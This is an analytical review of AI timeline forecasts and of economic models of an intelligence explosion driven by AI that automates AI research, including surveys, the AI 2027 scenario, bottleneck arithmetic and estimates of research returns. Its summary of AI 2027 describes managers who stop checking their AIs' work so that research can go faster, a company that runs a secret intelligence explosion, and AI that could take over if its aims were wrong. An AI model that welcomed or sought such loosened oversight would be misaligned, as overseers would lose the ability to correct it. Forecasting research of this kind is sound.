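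The gap between the forecast dates for AI beating people at every task and for AI automating every occupation has narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest survey. It is still large, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for why the gap exists. Sarma and colleagues report that framing a question differently can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

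The analysis requires judgement too. Each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 percent chance by 2035 and a 50 percent chance by 2060. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the choices involved in both steps. The method of combining answers can change the result. If three people give a 50 percent chance by 2030, 2045 and 2150 respectively, the median year is 2045 but the average is 2075. A 13-year change between surveys with similar methods is probably meaningful, but the exact year 2042 is much less so.

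### Forecasting platforms and individual forecasters

Forecasts moved faster on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events and build a record of accuracy. Over about five years, the average expected wait for AGI fell from roughly 50 years to roughly five, according to a chart that Forethought reproduces from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power moved in the same direction. These sources are not fully independent, because the forecasters read the same news and often each other's work.

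Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has moved his forecast later since 2023, Forethought confirms. He once gave 2027 as his median date for AI that could replace 99 percent of remote jobs. He now gives 2030, though for a slightly different definition: AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil, a researcher with much longer timelines, has moved his forecast earlier over the same period.

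| Forecaster | Level of AI | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 |
| Scott Alexander, blogger | Can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Toby Ord | Could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
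| Ege Erdil | Fully automates remote work | 2045 |

Most of these people are less certain than a single date suggests. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that his milestone will be reached by then, and about a 10 percent chance that it will take more than 25 years. Ord's 80 percent range runs from three years to 100. Someone who warns that AI could transform the world within three years may therefore have nearly the same forecast as someone who says it will probably take at least ten. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was much more definite. In early 2025 he said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and soon afterwards he said that comparable systems would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

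The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts about AI. In the 2025 results, the median expert expected significantly less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did, but the panel was divided. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50 percent of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10 percent.

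He also repeats a widely quoted misreading of a survey result, that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality, and the average answer was 23 percent. An expert could be certain that progress would not be rapid and still expect 23 percent of colleagues to describe it that way. The institute has since corrected the misreading, as noted in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

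### The causal chain in "AI 2027"

In April 2025 two groups published detailed and very different accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares the two.

In *AI 2027*, the decisive steps all take place inside an AI company:

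1. The company builds AI that writes software better than its best engineers, in early 2027.
2. It runs a large number of copies, and uses them for AI research.
3. The copies watch training experiments closely and stop the unpromising ones early, which frees computing power for better ones.
4. Research speeds up, so the company soon has AI that outperforms its human researchers at everything, and superintelligence by around the end of the year.

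The rest of the economy has hardly adjusted by then, but the company doesn't need to wait for it, because customers and regulators have no part in the loop. Its managers also give the AIs increasing freedom, since checking their work would slow them down. Kokotajlo and his colleagues present this as a plausible future and do not endorse the choices that lead to it. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's own median estimate was later than 2027, but many news reports treated the title, "AI 2027", as a firm prediction.

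Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated, very roughly, that the measurable quantities had advanced at 65 percent of the predicted pace, and judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule. At that pace, progress that the scenario expects in two years would take about three. The project was grading its own forecasts, and the predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends. The scenario's distinctive prediction is that automated research would suddenly accelerate progress in 2027.

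In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) rejects the first step in the chain. He argues that no AI had shown sustained self-improvement by November 2025, and that people had devised every major advance in AI design since 2023. This was a fair challenge to claims that the self-improvement loop was already running, but it is little evidence about whether more capable systems could start it.

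His evidence that progress did not accelerate has a serious flaw. He used a scaling law to calculate what the loss of successive models should be from the growth in computing power, rather than plotting their measured loss, so the curve would have been smooth however the models had actually performed. He also points out that yearly gains on the MMLU exam questions fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose nearly fivefold. But scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink once the best models answer most questions correctly.

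### The causal chain in "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but expect its economic effects to take decades. They divide progress into four stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people and firms start using the products, and finally organisations change their procedures and governments change their laws. Each stage depends on the one before it, but the earlier stages also need lessons that people can learn only in the later ones, so a company cannot finish all the research first.

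Second Thoughts illustrates the argument with two AI systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, because developers have to test each version on real roads and learn from what goes wrong. One company's cars, for example, began honking at one another in the middle of the night after gathering in the same car park, a problem hardly anyone would have thought to simulate.

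Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is closer to driving than to chess. Much of the knowledge it requires is a trade secret, or something experienced staff know but have never written down. Tests of AI tend to leave this knowledge out because it is hard to score. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests remembering and applying legal knowledge, which is only part of a lawyer's work. In medicine, a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's validation but then missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

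Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence would be as powerful as *AI 2027* supposes. A better chess player can look further ahead, but elections and wars involve so much chance that even a vastly more intelligent forecaster might do little better than a trained team of people. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform such teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

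If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting, there would be a limit to what an AI could plan, but an AI doesn't have to see further than people to have a large effect. A million copies of an excellent engineer, each working day and night, could change an industry even if none were better than the original. Their stronger argument is the need for feedback from real use. People who expect fast progress reply that programming needs little of it, because a computer can run code and check the result. They also expect an AI that gets extremely good at programming to learn general skills, such as planning, that carry over to other work.

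The measurements up to 2026 fit both accounts. Progress clearly sped up in programming and mathematics, the skills that *AI 2027* needs for its first step. The two accounts disagree mainly about whether these skills carry over to slower and messier work. They also disagree about whether companies will keep people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do so because poorly controlled AI is bad for business, and they want regulation to reinforce this. A company that believed its rivals were about to overtake it might decide otherwise.

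### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Growth economics has a simple way to show how much one slow stage matters. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth may be limited less by what an economy does well than by work that is essential and hard to improve. Suppose a share *s* of the working time on a project cannot be sped up, and AI makes the rest *k* times faster. Then:

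overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

| AI makes the rest … | If 30% of the time is fixed | If 10% is fixed | If 1% is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 times faster | 3.3 times | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 3.3 times | 9.9 times | 91 times |
| instantaneous | 3.3 times | 10 times | 100 times |

If a tenth of a project's time is fixed, the project can never go more than ten times faster. AI that speeds up the rest a thousandfold is hardly more useful than AI that speeds it up a hundredfold, because at a hundredfold the fixed tenth already takes up about 92 percent of the remaining time.

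This limits how far output can rise, but not how fast. If the whole economy became ten times as productive over 40 years, it would grow by about 6 percent a year. If the same change took ten years, growth would average 26 percent a year, well above the 19 percent that Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires. So the arithmetic alone doesn't show whether *AI 2027* or *AI as Normal Technology* is right.

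The fixed share may not stay fixed either. A drug company cannot finish a two-year trial in a week, but better predictions could help it choose which drugs to test, so that fewer trials fail. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that some limits exist for good reason. Societies probably won't, and in their view shouldn't, let AI developers run large numbers of experiments on people just to learn faster.

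### How quickly people take up AI

The adoption figures in *AI as Normal Technology* come from a study of the United States in August 2024. By then, 40 percent of adults had used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. But they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours, which raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

Those figures imply that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. Even if AI had done the work in those hours instantly, the overall speed-up would have been less than 4 percent, according to the bottleneck formula. So the total effect was small mainly because people used AI for so little of the working day. They may have used it so little because firms were slow to change, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or because the AI of 2024 could not do most of the work. If the second explanation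 is right, use should rise quickly as the systems improve.

Comparisons with the personal computer are just as ambiguous. Generative AI reached 40 percent of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while the personal computer had reached only 20 percent after three. But computers were expensive, while anyone with a phone could try a chatbot for free. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that, measured by hours of use, AI might have spread more slowly than the personal computer.

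In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander forecasts capability and adoption separately. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50 percent chance that it will be under ten. He compares AI with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread after it became invaluable for most jobs, and he thinks AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way, including its makers' revenue. His middle estimates together imply that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs by around the mid-2040s. That is close to the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, which is surprising because Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*.

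In November 2025 most of the people behind the two publications issued a joint statement of their shared views. They expected AI to be at least as important as the internet and models to reach top scores on most existing tests soon, but thought AI might still regularly fail at ordinary human tasks in 2029. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI, if it came soon, would not be a normal technology. Both groups considered a secret intelligence explosion inside a company dangerous and wanted governments to be able to detect one. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about whether strong AGI is near, so much of the dispute over speed depends on the older question of whether it will arrive.

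### Doubts about today's methods

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. He says they lack the understanding of the physical world that people and animals get from living in it. He thinks machines will eventually reach that level by another method.

Many researchers seem to share some of this doubt. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only 3.9 percent said AGI was impossible, while 22.3 percent said it already existed. But 52.4 percent thought it would require a fundamental discovery, and only 19.4 percent were confident that current methods would be enough. An even larger share, 69.6 percent, thought superintelligence would require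 a breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

The poll was small and run by a news site, so the exact percentages mean little. About 66 percent said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4 percent thought it needed a fundamental discovery, so at least 18 percent must have given both answers. Some of them may have been inconsistent, but others presumably expect the discovery to come soon. Someone who doubts today's methods can therefore still expect AGI within a few years.

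The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the reliability of neural networks, objects to using trends as evidence. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis examined METR's chart of time horizons and concluded that using it to predict what future AI will be able to do was misguided. A trend continues only as long as its causes do, and nobody has a well-tested theory of why AI can complete longer and longer tasks. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast for 2035 extrapolated from five years of data. It is less persuasive for the next year or two, because companies are still increasing the computing power and training that seem to have driven the trend.

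If LeCun and Marcus are right that something essential is missing, progress could also become harder to predict. A new method might arrive decades from now but then improve very quickly, because the data centres built for language models would give it the hardware overhang Bostrom described. Someone who doubts that AGI is near can therefore still have good reason to worry about a sudden rise in capabilities.

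### Whether AGI would transform society

Fisher and Severini think most of this debate asks when AGI will come or whether it will be good for people without first asking why anyone should expect it to transform society. They call people who largely take this transformation for granted "transformationalists" and people who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations "skeptics". In their view, the two camps mainly disagree about how technology has changed in the past and how far ahead anyone can predict it, so knowing how a neural network works does not settle the dispute.

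They use the long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis as an example. Kurzweil fits exponential curves to the history of technology. Modis fits S-curves, which start the same way but then level off, so early data cannot show who is right. Modis's method has also failed. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent, but about 92 percent of Americans now use the internet. His mistake shows that sceptics who rely on curves face the same difficulty as the people they criticise, but it does not vindicate Kurzweil, since no share of a population can grow exponentially for long.

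Fisher and Severini find a stronger reason for doubt in economics. One well-known study estimated that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so a country must double its research effort in that time just to keep its technology improving at the same rate. AI would have to make up for that decline before it could speed up progress. A few doublings of research effort would not transform much, but millions of tireless artificial researchers might, unless they ran into the bottlenecks described earlier.

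How convincing their question is depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, as in the AI Impacts surveys, it is hard to imagine society staying much the same unless people chose not to use them. If it means a system that matches people on a broad set of mental tasks, its effect could well be modest. Anyone who says AGI already exists, as 22.3 percent did in the Cybernews poll, has to accept that it can arrive before much else changes.

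Another study partly supports the idea that the two sides are not separated by their knowledge of the technology. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the arguments that guests made on a popular technology podcast, and compared optimists with pessimists. On the risk of human extinction, the two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that nobody can control superintelligence permanently, agreed about what AI could then do. They disagreed about how quickly it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast is a narrow sample, and its guests were discussing danger rather than AI's arrival. But such forecasts can turn out right or wrong, so the dispute is not purely a matter of outlook.

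Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in a coming transformation can reinforce itself. If companies and governments believe that whoever builds AGI first will gain a lasting advantage, each has a reason to hurry, even if the belief is false. LeCun argued on the podcast that breakthroughs spread through the technology industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

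## 2023 to 2026: models of AI that speeds up AI research

Both *AI 2027* and its critics accept that much depends on what happens once AI can do AI research. A scenario can describe this feedback loop but can't show how fast it would run or whether it would keep going. Since 2023, a small group of researchers, many of them economists, have tried to calculate both. In most of their models, better AI adds to the research effort while each further improvement gets harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

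### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* in 2023. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20 percent of the mental work in the economy and AI that could do all of it. His middle estimate was about three years, not counting the time firms would need to adopt the AI.

In the model, an AI's ability depends on the effective compute used to train it, which rises with higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. Users must specify how much effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do every task, and how much less is enough for one that can do 20 percent of tasks. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up work on chips and algorithms, so the later part of the gap between these two levels takes less time to cross than the earlier part.

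Suppose the gap in effective compute is 10,000-fold. Crossing it would take four years at the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues describe. If AI's help doubled the pace after two years, so that effective compute then grew 100-fold a year, crossing the gap would take three years in total.

The answer depends largely on the size of the gap, which nobody can measure. The same assumptions give a year and a half for a 100-fold gap and four and a half years for a millionfold gap. The model also assumes that enough effective compute will eventually produce every ability, which critics such as LeCun deny. Later work has mostly avoided both difficulties by addressing the narrower question of whether progress would keep accelerating if AI could already do all of AI research.

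### The software loop

A company needs years to build a chip factory, but it can use better software almost immediately. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson therefore asked whether software improvements could keep AI progress accelerating while computing power stayed the same. They argued that the feedback from better AI to faster research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

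Most models of this loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, so if A doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if λ is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year, and if β is positive, that percentage falls as the software gets better.

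While people do the research, L doesn't depend on A. Once AI does all of it, the size of the workforce depends on how much computing power is available to run it, C, and on how efficiently the software uses that power. In suitable units:

L = C · A

Putting this into the first equation and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since C is fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

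The ratio r, called the "returns to research effort", is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the input produces one and a half doublings of efficiency, so the AI workforce grows by more than the next doubling requires. If r is below 1, each round of progress supplies less research than the next round requires.

The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

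| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | the same | 1.15 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 0.29 years | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| Time for all ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. Even with r at 0.67 this happens eventually, but progress keeps slowing down.

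Papers use the letter r for different quantities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.2 in the first column, where the ratio is 1.5. The exponent and the ratio cross 1 at the same point but otherwise differ.

The ratio r shows whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly it does. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.87.

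### Estimates of r

When software efficiency and research input both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. The best-known recent estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Ho and Whitfill (2025) wrote for Epoch AI. They counted published papers to estimate research input in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and combined the counts with existing estimates of how fast software had improved in each field. Their central estimates of r ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9.

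Three other estimates give context for these. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, used a value based on computer vision. In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied computer chess, which has unusually good records of progress. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relied mainly on the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test. Tadepalli also compiled most of the figures below.

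| Estimate | Basis | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

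The ranges are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different methods and confidence levels. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill's range for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which is consistent with anything from a feedback loop that quickly fades to a very strong one.

Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research. For example, language models use "residual connections", an idea that owes a lot to computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. Adding outside research could raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in AI companies. The output data are equally crude, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress in each field and had to assume it was constant. If reasoning models sped up progress, the average would not show it.

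A more serious problem is that computing power grew enormously over the same years. Researchers may have found easy improvements each time bigger computers became available, and Davidson points out that this source of ideas would disappear if hardware stopped growing. For image recognition, he compares Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency doubled every nine months with OpenAI's estimate of every 16 months, which came from a method that held capability fixed. The slower figure would cut an estimate of r for computer vision by almost half.

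Tadepalli also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without individual innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that work better at larger scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and only the remaining 2.6-fold gain didn't depend on scale. If only that remaining gain counted, r would be about 0.1. This estimate is probably too low, because a company with today's computers could still discover methods that suit computers of that size. But the result shows that the historical record could overstate what research would achieve with fixed hardware.

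The published estimates therefore make an accelerating loop plausible but don't show that it is likely. Researchers can't distinguish an r of 1.2 from an r of 0.8 with the data, although the two values have very different consequences.

### From r to a speed

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to calculate how fast AI capabilities could rise. The 22 people who signed the paper in September 2026 include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Eth and Davidson also signed it, so the paper is not an independent check on their earlier work.

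The calculation assumes that AI has fully automated AI research. It uses the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, which is 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β:

1. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.
3. The growth rate has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.
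4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, these doublings take about 17 months in total.

Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues say this would happen if r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck emerged.

The 17-month estimate depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, although people who work in parallel usually get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill had called such values unrealistic and attributed them to having too little data to estimate each exponent separately. They hoped that their ratio would be more reliable. If the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with a λ of 1 and about three years with a λ of 0.6. These are still short periods, but a government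 could do considerably more in three years than in 17 months.

The calculation may also underestimate the speed of progress, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. If a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, that output would be enough for 20 million artificial researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives between 2 million and 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who work at frontier companies. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would stop using its computers for customers. But even a small part of such a workforce might speed up research immediately, before the loop had improved anything.

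The software also needs enough room to improve. Davidson and Houlden assumed that efficiency could rise by a factor of between a million and 10 million billion before it reached effective limits, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. The tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' calculation requires only about a 360-fold gain in efficiency. If the assumed range is roughly right, the limits of software would not prevent that speed-up, though a shortage of something else might.

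### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A company with a million brilliant researchers and one computer would make little progress, because nearly all of them would be waiting for results. The loop equation above omits computing power for experiments, since C includes only the computing power used to run the researchers.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a company will use about 2 percent more computing power per employee. When σ is above 1, an unlimited supply of researchers can make up for a fixed amount of computing power. When it is below 1, the fixed computing power caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

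*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. From how computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily replace computing power.

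Their other version of the model counts only experiments close to the size of the company's largest model, because results from small experiments may not carry over to large models. As models grew, the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. This version's estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are of no use without extra experiments.

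Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

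Ho and Whitfill considered a case between the two, with σ equal to 1. Extra researchers always help in this case, but only the researchers' part of the research effort grows. They used OpenAI's spending to estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the effort and researchers for one-third, and concluded that r should be divided by three. This would lower the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and leave all their other central estimates below 1 as well.

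They also used data on OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its computing budget rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency rose about threefold. With computing and staff weighted by their shares of spending, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency. This puts r at about 0.96, or about 0.3 after correcting for fixed computing power.

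This is the strongest evidence against a loop that accelerates through software alone. However, better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If small experiments remain informative, doubling efficiency doubles both the number of artificial researchers and the number of experiments they can run, so computing power is no longer a separate limit. If experiments have to match the newest models in size, the number of experiments doesn't rise, because the same improvement lets the company train models that are effectively twice as large.

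The main question is whether results from small experiments carry over to large models. Scaling laws show that some do, at least for loss. But the transformer's advantage is small at low computing power and large at high computing power, so researchers could have underrated it if they had run only small experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve, or by checking how well methods from small training runs work in large ones. Such tests would be much more informative than another analysis of the 27 observations, though only a few companies could afford to run the largest ones.

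A ceiling on research effort need not be a low one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an example with this formula:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and ρ, like σ, measures how easily the two inputs replace each other. With equal weights, as here, and ρ at −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83), L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers, L, grows. Research effort then approaches 2^5, or 32, times its starting level. Forethought puts the maximum speed-up at about 30 times. Progress would eventually stop accelerating, so by the long-run test there would be no explosion. But at the maximum speed, a year's worth of progress at the original pace would take about 12 days.

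### Data

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper on how these bottlenecks interact, lists data among the inputs that could weaken the loop. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People would also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that was better than they were.

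Reinforcement learning gets around part of this problem, because models learn from their own attempts instead of human examples. It should work for much of AI research, as it does for mathematics and programming, because an AI can change some code, run it and measure whether training became faster. It may work badly in biology, where results can take months.

A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make progress uneven than to stop the loop. AI could become very good at improving its own software while its knowledge of laboratory work or politics improved slowly. Ord makes a similar point about efficiency, arguing that even unlimited computing power might not help a model in fields with no clear way to score its answers, so one measure of AI could rise sharply while others hardly moved.

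### Tasks that resist automation

The loop equation assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do some essential part of it, that part limits the speed of the whole. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) studied whether a loop could accelerate anyway, in a model that includes both hardware and software. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and his coauthors found that it could in principle, provided that AI took over the remaining tasks fast enough. Acceleration would then depend on how quickly AI takes over those tasks rather than on whether any are left, and nobody has yet measured that rate well.

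Tadepalli applied this idea to software alone. He started from an odd feature of the simpler models, in which enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. He therefore separated two kinds of improvement. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the company still has to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks, while gains in capability alone spread the same AI workforce over more tasks.

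How much the remaining human tasks limit research depends on how well extra work of one kind can replace work of another. Without any such substitution, as in the earlier arithmetic, leaving a tenth of the work to people caps the speed-up at ten times. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61 for research tasks, which raises the cap to about 370 times. A small human share therefore need not hold research back much, though his value comes from models of the wider economy rather than from observations of AI research.

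Tadepalli estimated how quickly AI is taking over research tasks by combining METR's time horizons with the range of task lengths in METR's tests. He found that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. At that rate, five doublings would leave people about 1 percent of that work. His estimate seems optimistic, because choosing a research question is much less clearly defined than METR's tasks.

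Capability was well above Tadepalli's threshold of 1, with a central value of 3.45, but efficiency was only just above it, at 1.07. When he drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The rate at which AI gets cheaper to run mattered more than all the other inputs combined. Both conditions held in 85 percent of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

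His model leaves out computing power for experiments, which may be the tightest limit. It also treats an AI with better scientific judgement than any person as only more efficient, so it could miss an acceleration caused by unusually good ideas. Other models share this weakness. Ho and Whitfill say infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. Ord says most of these equations describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful than becoming cheaper.

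### Training runs and generation time

Even with enough researchers, experiments and data, some steps take time. Chan and colleagues note that training a frontier model can take three months or more. They calculate that when progress is ten times faster, efficiency doubles every two weeks. If each improvement had to wait for a new three-month training run, every new model would have to be about a hundred times more efficient than the last to keep up that pace.

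Companies could avoid some of the waiting by training an existing model further, or giving it better tools, instead of training a new one from scratch. More efficient methods would also shorten training runs, but nobody knows how much time all these approaches could save.

Ord has studied this limit in general. An AI has to finish an improvement before anyone can use it, but the loop equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*. It could be seconds for an AI that rewrites the instructions it works with, months for a new training method, or decades for a new chipmaking technology.

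He proves that AI ability can reach a vertical asymptote, where it becomes infinite at a finite date, only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period.
- The gains from all the generations add up to more than any finite amount.

Both conditions are necessary. Suppose ability starts at 2, and each generation takes a month and adds the square of the current level. Ability then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after four months, about 3.3 million. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, but ability is still finite at every date. Under the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², ability becomes infinite after half a month.

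Now suppose that each generation adds only 1 to ability but takes half as long as the last, as in Ord's chip example. Ability then becomes infinite at a finite date, even though each gain is small. This doesn't happen every time generations get shorter. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 months and so on, a thousand generations take about 7.5 months and a million about 14. The total time grows without limit, so ability is still finite at every date.

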